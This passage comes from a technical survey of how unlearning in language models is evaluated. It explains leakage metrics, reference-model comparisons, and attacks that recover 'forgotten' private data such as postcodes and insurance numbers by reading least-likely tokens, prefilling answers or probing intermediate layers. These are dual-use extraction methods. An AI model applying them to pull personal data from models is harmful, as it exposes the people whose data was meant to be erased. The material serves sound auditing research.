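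ROUGE-L scores the harmless wrong answer above the leaked one because the wrong answer repeats almost the whole reference sentence and changes only the genre. Any threshold that flags the leak therefore also flags the wrong answer. Cosine similarity scores the leak higher, but only by 0.04.

ROUGE also did poorly on TOFU in the faithfulness test of Dorna and colleagues, which used 60 models. It scored a random model with the target knowledge higher than a random model without it about 79 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent.

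Word overlap works better on MUSE, where the true answers consist only of key words, but it can still raise false alarms. For example, one of BLUR-NPO's answers to the Vodafone question contains the phrase "around 11,000 BT has cut", which has the correct number but attributes the cuts to a different company.

Entailment scoring can give partial answers too much credit. The true description of Ji-Yeon Park's work mentions leadership, personal growth, professional development and organisational effectiveness. An answer that left out organisational effectiveness still received a full score of 1. That score would be reasonable if leadership were the secret, but not if organisational effectiveness were.

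When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the TOFU test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they found much the same pattern as with entailment. This makes it less likely that errors specific to one metric explain the leakage. It does little to rule out lucky guesses, because they match the true answer and any accurate judge will mark them correct.

Scoring the retrained model with the same metric helps correct for lucky guesses and for harmless answers that the metric wrongly flags, since the retrained model's score includes both. This correction is less reliable if the unlearned model writes very differently from the retrained one, because garbled text may cause scoring errors that fluent text does not.

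### Why NPO's score stayed flat on WMDP

NPO's model kept choosing nearly the same letters on WMDP, so its score of 26 percent didn't rise with more tries, whereas random guessing would have raised it. To find out why, Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose it 12.4 percent of the time, RMU's model 62.5 percent and NPO's model 94.2 percent. In the normal test, NPO's model has to choose one of the four letters even though it gives all of them a low probability.

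The NPO model's free-form answers showed more damage. The model replaced words with strings of slashes and asterisks, and its answer to a question about contaminated peanuts drifted into an instruction to write a product description for a kitchen appliance. The judge model found almost no leakage in such answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe this damage as over-unlearning but also call NPO robust on WMDP. It is robust only in the sense that its output contains nothing useful, which would also be true of a broken model.

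*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) points out that the usual formulas for testing unlearning metrics penalise a metric if its score rises after quantisation or further training, but not if its score falls because of damage to the model's ability to write. An evaluator should therefore check fluency and performance on related retain-set questions before accepting a very low leakage score.

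The books half of MUSE probably contains another example. After 128 plain samples per question, SimNPO scored 0.16, BLUR-NPO 0.10, NPO 0.03 and GradDiff 0.00. The comparison has no retrained model, but a working model should name a correct Harry Potter character at least occasionally.

WMDP has no retrained model either, and its three-point judging scale makes the chance rate hard to estimate. The judge gives the highest score to an answer that explicitly supports the correct option, and the middle score to one that only provides relevant knowledge. A model with only textbook knowledge of biology could often get the middle score. RMU's score rises clearly with looser sampling, which shows that more relevant content appears, but some of it may be general knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

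### Exact text is harder to guess

A long exact copy is much less likely to be a lucky guess. Hayes and colleagues checked this by calculating how often Pythia 2.8B would reproduce exact passages from 10,000 emails in a 2007 spam-filtering dataset that was not in its training data. They compared this with the rate for their 10,000 Enron emails, which were in the training data.

Within 500,000 tries, 4.4 percent of the Enron passages had at least a 90 percent chance of appearing, compared with 0.3 percent of those from unseen emails. At a 10 percent threshold, the rate for unseen emails stayed close to zero until the number of tries exceeded 50,000. With far more tries, it was still below 1 percent, while the rate for Enron was above 5 percent.

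The 0.3 percent corresponds to about 30 emails, each with a sequence probability of at least five in a million. Standard phrases and repeated formatting could explain these probabilities. The control is imperfect because spam and ordinary messages from 2007 may be easier or harder to predict than business emails from Enron. But the difference in predictability would have to be large to explain a gap of this size.

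Probabilities multiply over a sequence, so even small uncertainty about each token makes a long passage almost impossible to guess. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5, the whole passage has a probability of about one in 10^15. A fact that needs only two tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of one in 100, so the model has a 72 percent chance of producing it at least once in 128 tries.

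An exact copy of a long, distinctive passage is good evidence of memorisation even without a reference model, but a short fact is not, nor is a long answer if the core metric checks only one word of it.

### Reporting the excess over a reference model

For each question, an evaluator can report

excess leakage = leak@k of the unlearned model − leak@k of the retrained model,

with the same prompt, decoding settings, number of tries and core metric for both. A positive value suggests that the unlearned model has kept something from the forget set. A large negative value suggests suppression or damage.

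The average excess should be reported with the results for each question, because positive and negative values can cancel out. The excess also depends on the number of tries. Suppose the unlearned model leaks a fact in 5 percent of answers and the retrained model guesses it in 2 percent. The excess is 0.28 after 16 tries but only 0.07 after 128, because by then both models have very likely produced the fact. A small excess after many tries may hide a clear difference in how often the models answer correctly.

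A single retrained model is also an uncertain reference, since retraining with a different random seed could change its guesses. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as numerical relationships between entities. It sets the retrained model's leakage to zero and uses the variation between three retrained models as the margin of error. The remaining leakage of KAU, one of the unlearning methods, was at least five times the largest standard deviation among the retrained models, so random variation in retraining is unlikely to explain it.

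*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that the comparison should also cover the model's internal representations, because two models can give similar answers while differing inside. This is stricter than a sampling test requires, but it fits the goal of removing the forget set's influence.

For large commercial models, a retrained reference usually doesn't exist. An older or smaller model that never saw the content can substitute, but a weaker model may also be worse at guessing, which would make the unlearned model's excess of correct answers look too large. Testers can also ask the unlearned model similar questions about people or events it can't have seen. If it gets the birthplaces assigned to invented people right as often as those of real people, its correct answers about real people are weak evidence of a leak.

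*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) applies a related idea to groups of examples. It compares the forget set with one reserved group from the training data and another from outside it to determine which one the forget set resembles. On models retrained without the forget set, the test classified at least 87 percent of the forgotten groups as outside the training data, so even correct unlearning would sometimes fail it.

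An evaluator can also estimate a chance rate from existing answers. For example, they can score the model's answers about one author's genre against the true genres of other authors, which shows how often an unrelated answer matches by luck or metric error. This requires no new samples, but it doesn't account for clues in the question. It would underestimate how easy it is to guess 669 after reading about route 666.

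## Content outside the top ranks that remains readable in the logits

Every measure based on the top of the ranking gives a perfect result for a token in last place. Its capped rank score (its rank divided by the cut-off, or 1 beyond the cut-off) is 1, its reciprocal rank is almost 0, and no realistic number of samples will include it. But if unlearning has pushed the correct token below every plausible alternative, someone who can read the logits can find it by looking for the least likely plausible answer.

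Gradient ascent tends to cause this because it keeps raising the loss on the correct token, −log p. If it acted directly on the logits, a step of size η would change them as follows:

correct token: −η × (1 − p_correct)
any other token i: +η × p_i

As the correct token becomes less likely, the downward push on its logit grows towards η, while the logits of other unlikely tokens hardly move. The correct token therefore falls below them. Real training changes the weights rather than changing the logits directly, so the formulas describe only the tendency.

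In the toy model, two steps of size 1 move Lima from second place to last, just below Cairo. After ten steps, Lima has a probability of about three in a billion, and its logit is about 8 below Cairo's. Lima would almost never appear in a sampled answer, but anyone who compares the four logits can tell which city the training targeted.

### An audit with invented people

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether private data can be read from the logits in this way. The researchers invented 400 people and gave each one a birth year between 1975 and 2005, one of eight blood types, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. Four differently worded questions about each item made 6,400 question-answer pairs. They trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on all the pairs until the models reproduced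 the answers word for word.

Each unlearning run targeted one kind of data. The forget set covered 20 people when the data was years of birth or blood types, and five when it was postcodes or insurance numbers. For each person in the forget set, the retain set had the same kind of data about ten other people with the same first name.

To test an unlearned model, the researchers gave it a question and the start of the answer, such as "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is". At each position, they considered only characters that fit the format and chose the least likely one, a method they call restricted inverse greedy decoding. Letters and digits alternate in a Canadian postcode, so they compared 26 letters at one position and ten digits at the next. For blood types, they computed the probability of each of the eight types and chose the least likely.

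One method was gradient ascent with a KL penalty, which discourages changes to the model's predictions on the retain set. After this training, the model answered postcode questions with nonsense, with an error of 100 percent. Choosing the least likely valid characters recovered about 97 percent of the supposedly forgotten postcodes. This appears to be a share of characters, because the error measure counts wrong characters. It is equivalent to one wrong character in five postcodes, which have 30 characters in total.

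Zimmerman's postcode was N5J2E7. The model's ordinary answer began 7766667888. Choosing the most likely valid characters gave J7B1B1, while choosing the least likely valid characters gave the correct postcode.

The next table shows the average error for two other kinds of data, with years first and insurance numbers second in each cell. For years, the error is the distance from the true year divided by 20, capped at 1. For insurance numbers, it is the number of single-digit changes needed to correct the answer, divided by nine.

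| Method | Ordinary answer | Most likely valid characters | Least likely valid characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.32 / 0.36 |
| GradDiff | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.44 / 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.85 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.07 / 0.11 |
| NPO | 0.50 / 0.87 | 0.50 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.84 |

For the three methods based on gradient ascent, restricting the answer to valid characters made little difference when the model still chose the most likely ones, because the information was at the bottom of the ranking.

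Quantisation recovered many facts in the *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* benchmark, but here conversion to 4 bits left the errors in the ordinary answers almost unchanged. It also damaged the trace in the logits. With the KL penalty, the error on insurance numbers for the least likely digits rose from 0.11 to 0.80.

### Preference optimisation hides the answer behind a refusal

Preference optimisation trains a model to answer forget-set questions with a refusal, but does not push the old answer to the bottom of the ranking. Hu and colleagues therefore chose the most likely valid characters for this method. The table gives the error for ordinary answers first, then for restricted ones.

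| Kind of data | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.57 → 0.08 |
| Blood type | 0.85 → 0.10 | 0.85 → 0.40 |
| Postcode | 0.47 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 0.30 |
| Insurance number | 0.53 → 0.33 | 0.62 → 0.27 |

An error of 0.03 means the recovered years were off by about 0.6 years on average. Since a wrong year is off by at least one, roughly 40 percent or more of the answers must have been exactly right. In one example, the model replied that it did not know when Emma Harris was born. When the researchers supplied "Emma Harris's year of birth is" and allowed only digits that fit a year, it continued with 1980, which was correct.

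DeepSeek-7B had not fully hidden the postcodes in the first place. The evaluation replaces a refusal with a random postcode, which would get about 93 percent of the characters wrong. The model's error was 0.47, so its ordinary answers still got about half of the characters right.

This kind of recovery may not require logits. If a provider lets users write the start of an answer and force the rest into a format, such as nine digits, users can recover content in much the same way through ordinary text generation. These features don't help against gradient ascent, because the correct characters are the ones the model is least likely to generate.

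### NPO leaves a weaker trace

NPO pushes the old answer down less as it becomes less likely. Differentiating its loss shows that each update has the weight

w = 2P^γ / (P^γ + P_0^γ),

where P is the answer's current probability, P_0 is its probability in the original model, and γ is a setting. The weight starts at 1. With γ = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is 100 times less likely than before. This could explain why the correct characters did not end up in last place.

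On years of birth, NPO's average error is 0.50, almost the same as the error of about 0.49 from picking a year between 1975 and 2005 at random. Gradient ascent scores 1.00 because its answers are strings such as 5555555555, which are further from the truth than any sensible guess. Hu and colleagues interpret NPO's low error as incomplete unlearning, but on this test its answers look more like those of a model that never had the information.

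A restricted beam search, which keeps the N most likely partial answers at each step, produced some evidence of a trace. For both postcodes and insurance numbers, the best of the final N candidates was closer to the true value than the best of N random guesses. For postcodes, this held whenever N was at least 10.

Random guesses are a weak comparison, however. The search could do better than chance because the model has learned which characters are common in the other people's data. Running the same search on the retrained model would show how much of the advantage comes from the forget set.

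### Why the retrained model shows little change

For the main test, Hu and colleagues did have such a control, a DeepSeek-7B model trained on all the invented data except the forget set. When they chose the least likely valid characters from this model, the error was the same as for ordinary answers on postcodes and insurance numbers, slightly lower on blood types, and slightly higher on years.

This would be expected if nothing had pushed the correct answers down. If a model has never seen a postcode, its least likely character is as uninformed a guess as its most likely one. Small changes are also unsurprising with 20 people, because a different answer about one person's blood type can move the average by five percentage points.

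The control also shows that the format does not give the answers away. Choosing the least likely characters after gradient ascent, GradDiff or the KL version always gave a lower error than the retrained model did with either decoding method.

Five postcodes are too few to estimate the recovery rate precisely, but even one complete match would be strong evidence against luck, because there are 17.6 million combinations of three letters and three digits. In the published examples, Zimmerman's entire postcode remained readable after unlearning with either GradDiff or the KL version, and one person's entire insurance number remained readable after each of the three methods based on gradient ascent.

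### Limits of the audit

The attack requires the scores of very unlikely tokens. Anyone who downloads the weights can compute them, but a provider can hide them by returning only the scores of the five most likely tokens.

The attack also requires a known format. A digit has only nine alternatives, so it is informative when the correct digit ranks last among the ten. A surname could begin with thousands of tokens, and many of them may be less likely than the correct one for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Even with numbers, the attack becomes harder if a model encodes three digits as one token, because the correct token then has 999 alternatives.

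Hu and colleagues assume that the auditor knows which unlearning method the developer used, and therefore whether to look at the top or the bottom of the ranking. This assumption matters less in practice, because an attacker without that knowledge could check the two candidates, one from each end.

The training was also unusually intense. The models had memorised the invented data perfectly, and the KL version made 80 passes over the postcodes it was supposed to unlearn. The researchers chose the settings with the best average of usefulness and error on the forget set. That average keeps rising when error goes above chance level, so it favours models in which the correct answer has fallen too far. A method such as MASC, which stops once most of the forgotten tokens are below a threshold, might leave a weaker trace.

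The results for GradDiff support this concern about overtraining. As training continued, the error of ordinary answers rose while the error of the least likely characters fell, so more unlearning made the data harder to sample but easier to read from the logits.

Higher learning rates sometimes removed the trace, but they also severely damaged the model. With the KL penalty and a learning rate of 0.001, the inverse method recovered nothing in one test, and the model's accuracy on the data it should have kept dropped to nearly zero.

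An evaluator can check for this problem by ranking the correct token among only the valid alternatives and looking at both the top and the bottom of that ranking. Suppose the correct digit ranks 90,000th in a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and the other nine digits all rank above it. The correct digit is outside both the top 100 and the bottom 100 tokens, but it is the least likely of the ten digits. If no trace of the number remained, the correct digit should rank last among the ten about one time in ten.

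### Reading the intermediate layers

A model's final logits may contain no trace of an answer that is still visible at an earlier layer. Each layer updates the hidden state in turn, and normally the final matrix converts only the last version into logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state after an earlier layer to rank the vocabulary at that point.

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) used the logit lens to recover facts they had edited out of a model. In one example, the prompt is "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" and the deleted answer is "Spain". "Spain" no longer appears among the most likely final tokens, but it still ranks near the top in some earlier layers.

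They count an attack as successful if the correct answer is anywhere in a candidate set of at most B tokens. This criterion fits an attacker who can check B passwords or harass someone at B possible addresses. It also fits a person who wants their address deleted and would object to finding it on a list of 20 candidates.

The head projection attack collects the k most likely tokens from each of several layers, so taking five tokens from each of four layers gives at most 20 candidates. The probability delta attack compares neighbouring layers and collects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most. A token whose probability falls sharply may still rank high. The attack would miss a token that is extremely unlikely in every layer, because its probability can barely change between layers.

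The main experiment used 587 facts with one-token answers that GPT-J could originally produce. Patil and colleagues deleted these facts one at a time with ROME, a method that edits a weight matrix in a single layer. The next table shows how often each of three attacks found the answer among 20 candidates. In the rephrasing attack, another model rewords the prompt and the attacker samples ordinary answers.

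| Training objective | Head projection | Probability delta | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output the word "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Lower the answer's probability | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Output a false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% |
| Head-Projection defence | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Max-Entropy defence | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |

Training the model to output a false answer left the true answer almost fully exposed in the earlier layers. The Head-Projection defence keeps the answer out of the top k tokens across several layers, and the Max-Entropy defence flattens the token distributions in those layers. Max-Entropy blocked both attacks on the hidden layers nearly completely, but rewording the question still recovered more than a quarter of the answers.

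Some of these recoveries may be guesses. The prompt about the university contains the word "Madrid", so even a model that was never trained on text about the university would probably have Spain among its 20 candidates.

The logit lens can also miss information. It applies the model's final matrix to earlier layers, but that matrix fits the last hidden state, and earlier layers may represent the same content in a different form. A decoder trained for a specific layer, like those used in PARS, may therefore find an answer that the logit lens doesn't. A low success rate with the logit lens doesn't show that the content is absent from the layers.

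### The resistance score of REVS

Ashuach and colleagues adapted these attacks to test REVS, their rank-editing method. Their candidate set for the logit-lens attack includes the k highest-ranked and k lowest-ranked tokens from every layer, so it can contain an answer that unlearning has pushed to the bottom of the ranking.

To score a secret, they extend Efficacy@k, the largest capped rank score among its target tokens, to every layer:

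Resistance@k = min over all layers of Efficacy@k in that layer.

A small example shows that the minimum can miss a leak spread over two layers, although it is meant to identify the layer where the secret is easiest to extract.

| | Token A | Token B | Largest score in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest score across layers | 0 | 0 | |

Efficacy@k is 1 in both layers, so the formula gives a resistance of 1, the best possible score. But layer 1 reveals token A and layer 2 reveals token B, so an attacker who pools the candidates from both layers has the complete secret. Taking the minimum over layers for each token, and then the maximum over tokens, gives a score of 0 instead.

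The printed formula is correct for an attacker who must take all the tokens from one layer. The reversed order fits the pooled candidate sets better and can never give a higher score.

The formula also doesn't match the candidate sets at the bottom of the ranking. A token in last place has a capped rank score of 1, even though the attacker's candidate set includes it. The mismatch would disappear if the code measured each token's distance from the nearer end of the ranking.

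Ashuach and colleagues mention a demonstration of REVS's robustness to extraction attacks in the introduction to their code repository, but they don't specify the order in which they combine the scores. The published results are compatible with either order. On Llama-3-8B, almost all resistance scores for the logit-lens attack match Efficacy@100 for the final output. For REVS, the matching scores were 99 percent for social security numbers, 60 percent for email addresses and 78 percent for web addresses.

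If the final output counts as one of the layers, neither version of the score can exceed Efficacy@100 for any secret, so equal averages mean that the attack gained almost nothing from the earlier layers, at least by this measure. If the code follows the printed formula, a secret's tokens could still be exposed in different layers, as in the example. If the code takes the minimum for each token first, the equal averages rule this out for tokens near the top of the ranking.

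The delta attack provides no useful evidence on Llama-3-8B because resistance to it was already between 91 and 97 percent before any unlearning, when the model could recite every secret. A high score after unlearning therefore does not show that REVS or any other method worked.

Pooling candidates would also give an attacker many guesses to check. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so taking 100 tokens from each end of every layer's ranking gives up to 6,400 candidates for one token, about 5 percent of the vocabulary. A secret with two unknown tokens would have up to 41 million candidate pairs. Finding both tokens in such a large set is much weaker evidence of a practical leak than finding an answer among the 20 candidates used by Patil and colleagues.

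### Which claims need logit access

Sampling alone can support a claim about what users of a hosted model will see. If the provider shows only text and fixes the decoding settings, an evaluator can estimate how often answers reveal a secret without inspecting the logits. A correct token at the bottom of the ranking does not expose the secret to those users unless they can tell that it is missing from the output.

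In the toy model, Cairo has a probability of about nine in a million after ten steps of gradient ascent. An observer who can only sample answers would have to draw about 330,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing Cairo at least once and so identifying Lima as the only missing city, while an observer with the logits can identify Lima with one calculation.

An evaluator needs access to the logits to show that a model retains no readable trace of the forget set. The evaluator also needs them to show that the weights are safe to publish, because anyone who downloads the weights can read the lowest-ranked tokens and the intermediate layers. If the claim covers the intermediate layers, the evaluator needs the hidden states too, because the final logits may look the same as those of a model that never learned the secret.

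Evaluators with access to the logits still need to sample. A set of logits applies to only one prompt and one beginning of an answer, while users can ask in many ways. After the Max-Entropy defence, an evaluator using only the logit lens would have found 1.7 percent of the deleted facts, while sampled answers to reworded prompts revealed 27.9 percent.
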